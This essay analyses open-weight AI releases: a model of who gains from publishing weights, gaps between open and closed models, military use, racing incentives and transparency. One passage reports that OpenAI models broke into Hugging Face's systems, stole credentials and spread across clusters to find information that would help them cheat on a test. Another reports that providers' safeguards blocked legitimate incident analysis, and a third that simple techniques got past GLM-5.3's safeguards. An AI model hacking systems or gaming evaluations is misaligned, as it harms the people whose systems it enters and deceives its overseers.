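Commey turns this idea into a mathematical model in which a developer withholds a powerful AI system, and both sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. The adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, distil the system or use a foreign release. Defenders usually have less money and fewer illegal options.

Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The probability that it still has none after t years is exp(−λt). If the developer publishes the weights instead, everyone has the capability from the first day. But some would have had it by then anyway, so the release adds only

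q · exp(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group.

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (an average wait of just over a year) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). It is close to zero for opportunistic attackers because they have almost no other way to get the capability. The table shows what a release adds if the model is equally useful to all three groups (q = 1).

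| Group | After six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers (λ ≈ 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After a year, the release has added more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries were more likely to find a substitute without it. This supports a common argument for openness, that withholding a model delays a hospital's security team more than it delays a foreign spy agency. The difference is small, though, at 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries, partly because Commey assumes that the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95).

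Other rates reverse the result. If λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 0.82 to adversaries after a year and only 0.22 to defenders. Those rates might apply when a developer's security keeps spies out but most defenders can soon buy access to something similar. Adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so the release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

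A strong foreign release raises both rates. Once Moonshot had published K3, an American hospital and a Russian spy agency could download it on the same day. They then differ only in whether they can run the model and whether they are allowed to. If the US banned Chinese models, American defenders would obey but foreign spies would not, so the ban would lower λ only for defenders.

### Which policy comes out best

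Knowing who gains most does not settle whether to publish, because a small gain for attackers could do more harm than a large gain for defenders prevents. Commey therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies:

- The developer keeps the model behind a controlled service.
- It gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights.
- It publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards.
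- It publishes them immediately, with hardly any safeguards.

Sophisticated adversaries can strip out safeguards, but Commey assumes that safeguards still discourage many casual attackers.

Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so Commey used illustrative values and tested how much the answer depends on them. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8 per cent.

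He then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with the narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wider ones. Publishing with safeguards did only slightly better with the wider ranges, at 33.4 per cent. These percentages are not the probability that a policy is right, because they changed when only the assumptions about plausible inputs did.

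The exercise is more useful for showing which facts matter. In this model, the case for withholding weights depends more on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do than on how soon a rival state would catch up. Controlled access won in only 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. It won in 25.3 per cent when sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and in 12.9 per cent when they were fastest.

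Commey also considers a rival state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model takes nothing from that state, but it may deprive the developer's own country of defensive tools. Withholding it is therefore worthwhile only if this prevents enough misuse by others, or enough lasting damage, to make up for that loss.

### How far behind are open models?

Whether rivals already have substitutes depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers have measured this in several ways.

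For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison with Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills.

Two government bodies ran their own tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on hacking, software,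 science and mathematics.

| Measured by | Open model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | General ability | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
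| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking | About 4 months |

The gaps Raschka measures grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By his figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American company that wants to run a model on its own machines can get a better one from China than from any American developer.

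CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading closed models in hacking than in general ability, but Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking than in general ability. They used different tests and partly different models, so both results could be right. AISI's comparison over time is easier to interpret. It had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, and by the summer of 2026 that gap had narrowed.

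Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The difference may arise because models saw material from the public tests during training. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular found that remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful bug-finding runs it examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates their scores too. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models.

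### Why months do not measure military advantage

A gap measured in months can mislead, because it shows when a closed model first reached a certain score but not how much closed models have improved since. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. On a test of building working attacks against part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent. Hacking ability improved a lot in four months that spring, but in a quieter year it might improve very little in the same time.

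The tests are also easier than real operations. Nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios that were more realistic, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but a military would hardly rely on the model in a war.

A state that wants to shut down an enemy's power grid needs to know what equipment the grid uses, get in unnoticed and keep its access until it wants to attack. A model can help with each step, but the state also needs intelligence, trained staff and months of preparation. Commey therefore distinguishes three periods: the gap between release dates, the time a particular group needs to obtain a usable substitute, and the time it takes to turn a model into an attack or a repaired system.

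The same gap can matter much more to one part of a government than to another. Six months is valuable to a hacking unit with a list of unpatched software flaws, but much less so to an air force that takes years to bring a new system into service.

### What the Chinese military has done with open models

The best-known example of military researchers using a rival country's open weights is fairly modest. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence and answering questions about it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban in China.

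The paper showed that people connected to the PLA could adapt an American model without permission, but not that the PLA had put ChatBIT into service or gained a new ability from it. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records to adapt the model and did not explain how they defined its performance. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama too.

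By 2025 Chinese military institutions were turning to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

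This is better evidence of serious interest than a single paper, but an army's procurement notices don't show whether the systems it wants to buy work. The university's figure of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds measures speed, not the quality of the assessments.

The change from Llama to DeepSeek fits Commey's formula. When Meta released the first Llama models in 2023, Chinese researchers had few good alternatives they could adapt. Two years later they had several Chinese ones, so another American release of similar quality would have added little.

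Publishing DeepSeek's weights probably added little to the PLA's capabilities either. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so the Chinese government could very likely have obtained the model even if the weights had stayed closed. Foreigners could not have, so they gained far more from the release than the PLA did.

### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open models, was one of those foreigners. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its systems to look for secret information that would help them cheat in a test, as OpenAI later explained. At the time, Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent had got in through a malicious dataset, stolen passwords and other credentials, and spread through several of its computer clusters over a weekend.

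Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first asked leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attacker. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It helped them work out in hours what would usually have taken days, including which credentials the attacker had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The log and the stolen credentials in it never left Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the break-in.

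In this case, a Chinese release helped an American company defend itself against an unreleased American model. But this was a single incident, and Commey points out that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse this kind of work or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the investigation's success. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which many victims of an attack would not have.

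Defenders could also get this help without the weights being published. Commey suggests that providers could offer emergency access with fewer restrictions to people whose identity they have checked. Another option is to give important organisations a vetted model to keep on their own machines. Either arrangement would help defenders without giving criminals the model, but somebody has to set it up before an attack. Hugging Face itself supports safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

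### Can defenders move fast enough?

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that criminals can change their tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The head start lasted about five months, until Zhipu released GLM-5.3 with similar abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the open model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulations. These researchers work for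 Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Irregular's tests gave a similar result, with GLM-5.3 refusing none of the attack tasks.

Commey has a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a selected defender has its protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take a little under five months on average. With λ at 0.95, a five-month head start works about 55 per cent of the time.

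If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), even a full year works only 11 per cent of the time. More time would hardly help, because adversaries usually find a substitute before defenders are ready.

After a defender finds a flaw, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before those fixes reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

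Delangue's argument therefore works best for software that updates itself quickly, since one repair can protect millions of people. Papadatos is more persuasive about hospitals and power companies, which often run old equipment and can't easily shut it down to install an update. An open model may help these organisations find flaws too, but it does not help them make repairs much faster.

### Third parties and the remaining bottleneck

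Most third parties that use open models are not attackers. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) covers a survey for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models. The survey found that 79 per cent of developers used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into a finished product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. An analyst at SlashData, which worked on the survey, blamed a shortage of mature tools and support more than the quality of the models.

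Hardware also keeps many people from using the best open models. Kimi K3 needs a cluster that few organisations own, and people who must run a model on modest equipment face a wider gap between open and closed models than it appears. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below.

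People can avoid this problem by paying a company that already runs the model, but they then give up the privacy that helped Hugging Face, and the company can monitor them or cut them off. A government that downloads K3 to avoid relying on foreign suppliers may still depend on somebody else's data centre.

Compute is a much weaker barrier to a single cyberattack. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was the weakest of the three, and the figures leave out the labour and equipment that a real attack requires. Still, a criminal who needs only one success can afford many attempts. Hardware limits do more to restrain someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once or keep a very large model entirely private.

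The barrier also falls with time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. If that pace has continued, a model as capable as K3 could run on a good home computer by the summer of 2027. People who cannot use today's largest open models may therefore get the same capabilities a year later from smaller ones.

During that year, a release most helps those who already have chips. Commey tested what happens when defenders and adversaries take different amounts of time to put downloaded weights to use. With his baseline values, publishing immediately with safeguards worked better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries. A spy agency with its own cluster could begin the same day, while a small hospital might have to wait for its software supplier.

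Between states, the country with the most computing capacity gains the most from a release, whichever side publishes the weights. For example, American companies and agencies can run far more copies of K3 than Moonshot can.

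## Does free release speed up the race or slow it down?

A company can charge for a model only if it offers something that free models do not. Better free models therefore reduce the company's earnings, which might make it less willing to fund the development of the next model or more anxious to stay ahead. Governments do not depend on sales, so they may react differently.

### What a closed developer can charge

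jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, argued that open models probably do not make companies race harder, and may do the opposite. The argument rests on a simple model. One company sells a closed AI model to identical customers, who will pay only for the amount by which it beats the best free one. Its revenue is

customers × days × (daily value of the closed model − daily value of the best free model)

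Suppose a company sells a closed model to a million customers. The model is worth $3 a day to each of them, and the best free model is worth $1. The company can charge each customer the $2 difference, so it earns $2 million a day. If somebody publishes a free model worth $2, the company earns $1 million a day. Over 100 days, it earns $100 million instead of $200 million. If the closed model cost $150 million to train, a company that expected the better free model would not have trained it.

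By contrast, a company that already has the $3 model would gain $1 million a day by upgrading to one worth $4, whether the free model is worth $1 or $2. Its daily revenue would rise from $2 million to $3 million in the first case and from $1 million to $2 million in the second. The better free model lowers the company's revenue but doesn't change its incentive to upgrade.

The incentive can fall if the company expects free models to improve. In the next table, the best free model is worth $2 for the first 40 days, and a new one may be available for the remaining 60.

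| Best free model after day 40 | Revenue if the company keeps its $3 model | Revenue if it upgrades to $4 | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still worth $2 | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Worth $3 | $40 million | $140 million | $100 million |
| Worth $3.50 | $40 million | $110 million | $70 million |
| Worth $4 | $40 million | $80 million | $40 million |

If the free model is worth $3 or less, the company still gains $100 million from upgrading. At $3.50, the free model is worth more than the company's old model and halves the value of the upgrade for 60 days. If the upgrade costs $80 million, the company goes ahead in the first two cases but not in the last two.

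The effect also depends on the size of the upgrade. If a free model worth $3.50 is coming, the gain from upgrading to a model worth $4 falls by 30 per cent, but the gain from upgrading to one worth $5 falls by 15 per cent, from $200 million to $170 million. Free models may therefore discourage small improvements while leaving companies with good reason to attempt large ones.

### Companies with debts and optimistic founders

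A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* imagined a developer that would prefer not to push AI forward as fast as possible. With no free competitor, it can keep earning money from its existing model. When free models come close it has to race, and if they catch up it goes bankrupt. Someone replied that this argument holds only if a small lead matters more to the developer than further gains beyond it.

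That is true of any company with bills to pay. Suppose the seller of the $3 model needs $500,000 a day for salaries and interest. It can ignore a free model worth $1, but if the free model is worth $2.80, the seller earns only $200,000 a day and must upgrade or close. The upgrade adds $1 million a day in both cases, but in the second the company also needs it to survive.

Other commenters pointed out that a company expecting a free equivalent of its product would want to release something better before its customers left, and that start-up founders tend to be unusually confident of success. They may keep training models for some time after the profits stop justifying it. Published methods could also make the next closed AI model cheaper to train, and jessicata lists this effect among those the model of the race leaves out.

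Customers also pay for things other than quality. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, covering May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well. Some customers were probably paying for reliability, or to avoid the trouble of switching. Running a free model also costs money. A full set of benchmark tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3's price drew less business from closed models than one would expect of a free model.

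Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" after Kimi K3's launch. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* agrees, arguing that lower profits leave closed laboratories with less money for future models, and welcomes the slowdown because it gives society longer to deal with new capabilities. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* notes that Ball's employer sells closed models and faces growing price pressure from free ones. Anyone who wants a slower race could still cite his argument in favour of open weights.

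### Why a government might react differently

One commenter on jessicata's post thought open models reduce the commercial incentive to race but can increase the strategic one. For example, China's government might think it is too far behind to catch up, and spend its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI instead. If somebody then publishes a strong model and Chinese researchers learn enough from it to come close to the best models, the government may decide that a larger programme is worthwhile.

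Suppose a government would value matching its rival at $500 billion, and a serious attempt would cost $50 billion. If it gives itself a 5 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth $25 billion on average, so it stays out. If a free model raises the chance to 20 per cent, the attempt is worth $100 billion, so it joins the race.

Another commenter objected that a company that is behind could reason the same way. The answer was that free models make training easier for the company but also make the result less profitable, whereas a government can largely ignore the lost profit. The government may care mainly about whether some country gets far enough ahead to dominate the others.

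The same concern with dominance can also imply that free release slows the race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing is less of a disaster, so better security raises the stakes and encourages states to race. Publishing the best model should lower the stakes just as theft does. If the government in the example expected its rival to publish everything, a programme of its own might be worth only $100 billion. A 20 per cent chance of that is worth $20 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government would again stay out.

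Developers with the best models mostly keep them closed, and the best free models trail by several months. A trailing government can learn enough from free models to believe that it can catch up, while still fearing the leader's closed models. This partial openness may encourage states to race more than complete secrecy or complete openness would. This conclusion is theoretical, though, and a government that raised its spending after a foreign release could have had many other reasons.

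### What investors feared, and what happened next

Taboga compared share price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and K3, measuring from the close of the first day of each period to the close of the last. For R1 he used 24 to 27 January 2025, several days after the release, because prices moved only once people had begun using the model and analysts had studied it. For K3 he used 15 to 17 July 2026.

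| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | Not available | −17.1% |

The main American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but R1 coincided with much heavier losses for Nvidia. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported, and analysts later questioned them, but investors seem to have concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. If they had been right, R1 would have slowed the hardware race.

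Moonshot did not claim anything so dramatic for K3. Taboga thinks investors saw Moonshot as one more credible supplier at existing prices, which would explain why smaller Chinese laboratories lost the most. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) called the fall in Nvidia's shares misguided, since running the most capable version of K3 takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips.

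Taboga warns against reading these changes as effects of the two models. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Such news could have exaggerated a model's effect or hidden part of it. Share prices also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what AI companies later did.

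Demand for chips grew, despite expectations that it would fall. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 was released to 58 trillion in late July 2026. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI saw their share of that traffic fall from 64 to 23 per cent, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold.

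The most important thing jessicata's model omits may be changes in the number of customers. If a better free AI model cuts what a company can charge from $2 to $1 but three times as many people pay for AI, the company earns $3 million a day instead of $2 million. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which people who learn to use a resource more efficiently often end up using more of it.

These figures are evidence against the idea that a strong free model will make investment collapse, but they do not show that R1 accelerated the race. AI agents and models that reason at length use far more tokens per task, so demand would have grown anyway, and it might have grown faster without free competition. The figures are much weaker evidence against a small slowdown of the kind Interconnects expects, which would be hard to see in such a fast-growing industry.

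### OpenAI changes course

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that the company described the release as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. She thinks it was clearly also a response to open competitors.

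OpenAI also made a political case for releasing gpt-oss. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes AI models as a form of soft power and says that offering gpt-oss to governments would help build the world's AI on "US-led rails". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, stated the fear behind this more explicitly in Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025), warning that Chinese companies could dominate with open models designed to run best on Huawei's chips.

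jessicata's reasoning implies that a company selling closed models should not want good free models to exist. In *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b*, VentureBeat expected gpt-oss to take some business from OpenAI's paid models. But if Chinese companies have already published a free model worth $2, OpenAI can publish another worth $2 without further lowering the price of its $3 model. OpenAI may even gain if people who start with gpt-oss later buy more from it. Its president, Greg Brockman, expected customers to prefer a single provider for everything and thought the release would be "very good for our existing business", according to Semafor's *OpenAI introduces new open models rivaling offerings by China's DeepSeek*.

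OpenAI also gave away less than it could have. The larger gpt-oss model was roughly as good as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, and GPT-5 was due within weeks. The analyst Dylan Patel said OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from architectural components already public. Foreign laboratories received useful weights but learned little about how OpenAI trained its best models.

### Washington's plan for open models

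Two weeks before the release of gpt-oss, the White House published its national AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It calls for leading open models "founded on American values".

The plan then proposes modest measures to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power, give researchers more access to private companies' models and data, and encourage small businesses to use open models. It leaves developers to decide whether to release a model, and none of these measures pays or requires them to do so.

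The passage on open models in America's AI Action Plan does not mention China, but the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* traces the debate behind it partly to DeepSeek's R1. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the plan's support for American open-source AI a surprise. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that this support came even though some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

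In March 2025, before the government released its new plan, OpenAI told the White House that America needed both open and closed models. In August it presented gpt-oss as fitting that plan. Companies with models to promote can influence what a government sees as a strategic need, so a policy that looks like one state's response to another may have begun partly as a company's sales argument.

### Is this an action–reaction race?

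In an action–reaction arms race, each state builds more weapons in response to the other's buildup. There is good evidence that Americans have responded to Chinese AI releases. Altman changed his mind after DeepSeek's success, and about eighteen months later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still arguing for the same kind of response. He told Rogin and Frankel that unless America led on open source, China could become "the world's AI producer".

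There is less evidence that Chinese companies respond to American releases. DeepSeek and Alibaba published comparable models within weeks of gpt-oss, but they had probably been working on them for months. Chinese companies respond more visibly to each other. The weekend after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. According to Interconnects, Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed and sold access to them through its cloud business.

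American companies also answered K3 with closed models. A few days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on a leading index. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Nobody could have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 can at most have led Anthropic to launch it sooner.

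Competitors' releases have therefore influenced what companies publish, and perhaps when. It is much less certain whether they have made either country train more powerful models sooner. So far this looks more like competition between companies, with some government encouragement, than an arms race between states. It could become one if Washington began paying for open models because Beijing did, or if either government ordered faster training in response to a release.

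### Have companies cut their safety tests?

A company that hurries to publish may test its model less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that testing before open releases varied widely between developers. In 2025, Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework, though the framework had never committed it to publishing one. A company may also do little testing and release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

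These findings show that testing is uneven, but not that competition has shortened it. Meta might have published no assessment even without competitors. Better evidence would come from comparing how long the same company tested similar models before and after a competitor's release, which Özcan and colleagues do not do.

In the best-documented case, the prospect of open release slowed the developer down. OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in mid-July 2025, when it was under obvious pressure from Chinese models. Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). The delay lasted about three weeks. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the reason, but the company did publish an account of demanding tests.

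OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff trained the larger model further on biology and hacking to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Even then, it stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in either field. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

In theory, competition should shorten testing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model in which companies all prefer a slower and safer race, but none can easily slow down alone. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. The model covers AI companies in general, not open releases specifically.

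Competition can also weaken caution even when no company shortens its tests. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological capabilities of existing open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one of those models nearly matched even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but every release raises the baseline for the next, so each small step in a long series could pass. Ten releases, each 5 per cent more capable than the last, would raise capability by about 63 per cent. OpenAI's "High" level is a fixed limit that such a series would eventually reach, but a company without a fixed limit could keep publishing on the ground that its competitors' models were almost as dangerous.

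## Does release show rivals what they need to know?

Publishing a model's weights gives away a capability, but it doesn't necessarily make a state transparent, which would mean letting rivals learn what it can do and what it intends to do. People who argue for openness often treat release and transparency as the same thing. Moonshot gave everybody K3 without having to reveal what else it was training. Anthropic and OpenAI did the opposite in December 2026, when they announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet but kept both the models and the methods to themselves.

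### A published model is a minimum

A published model gives rivals only a lower bound on what its developer can do. Governments also worry about models they cannot test. According to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes China as promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed American model.

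A release can make a government less uncertain about its rival's capability but more worried, because it can also raise the government's estimate of that capability. Suppose the government thinks its rival's best model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 on some scale of capability, so its average estimate is 1. The rival then publishes a model at 1.2. If the government learns only that the rival's best model is at least that good, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 2, and the average rises to 1.6.

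Developers differ in how close their published models are to their best ones. Liang says DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs for customers, so its gap may be small. But outsiders cannot confirm that DeepSeek has nothing better in its laboratory, and they can learn nothing from its releases about what the Chinese military is building.

Weights reveal even less about a state's intentions, which matter most in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A government could publish a good model every month while secretly training a much more powerful one, and so fall far short of the openness Bohr wanted.

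### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Even full knowledge of a rival's capabilities might not make a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

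If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams, with µ at 2 and e at 1.

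| What the teams know | Capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' choose complete safety, because the added risk from cutting it would cancel out the better chance of winning. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team, with a capability of 1.5, therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

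When both capabilities are public, the leader has to consider how well its rival could do by taking no precautions. A rival with a capability of 1.2 could score 1.2, so a leader with a capability of 1.5 can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind. If the rival's capability is only 0.3, the same leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

Public knowledge therefore raises the risk of disaster when teams are close in capability and lowers it when they are far apart. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. The average is highest with public knowledge because it adds more risk in close races than it removes in distant ones.

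This ranking depends on the values of µ and e. If µ is 1 and e is 0.5, teams that know their own capabilities are safer if they also know their rivals', which lowers the average risk from 56 to 42 per cent. The risk is zero if teams know neither, but it is hard to imagine a laboratory that knows nothing about its own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues reply that developers know what resources they have without knowing how hard AI is to build. That was more convincing in 2013 than it is now, when developers can test models that already exist.

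### When it makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of this model but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, which has two states, the chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where its lead is its score minus its rival's, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a state a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 86 per cent if m is 6, and almost 100 per cent if m is 20.

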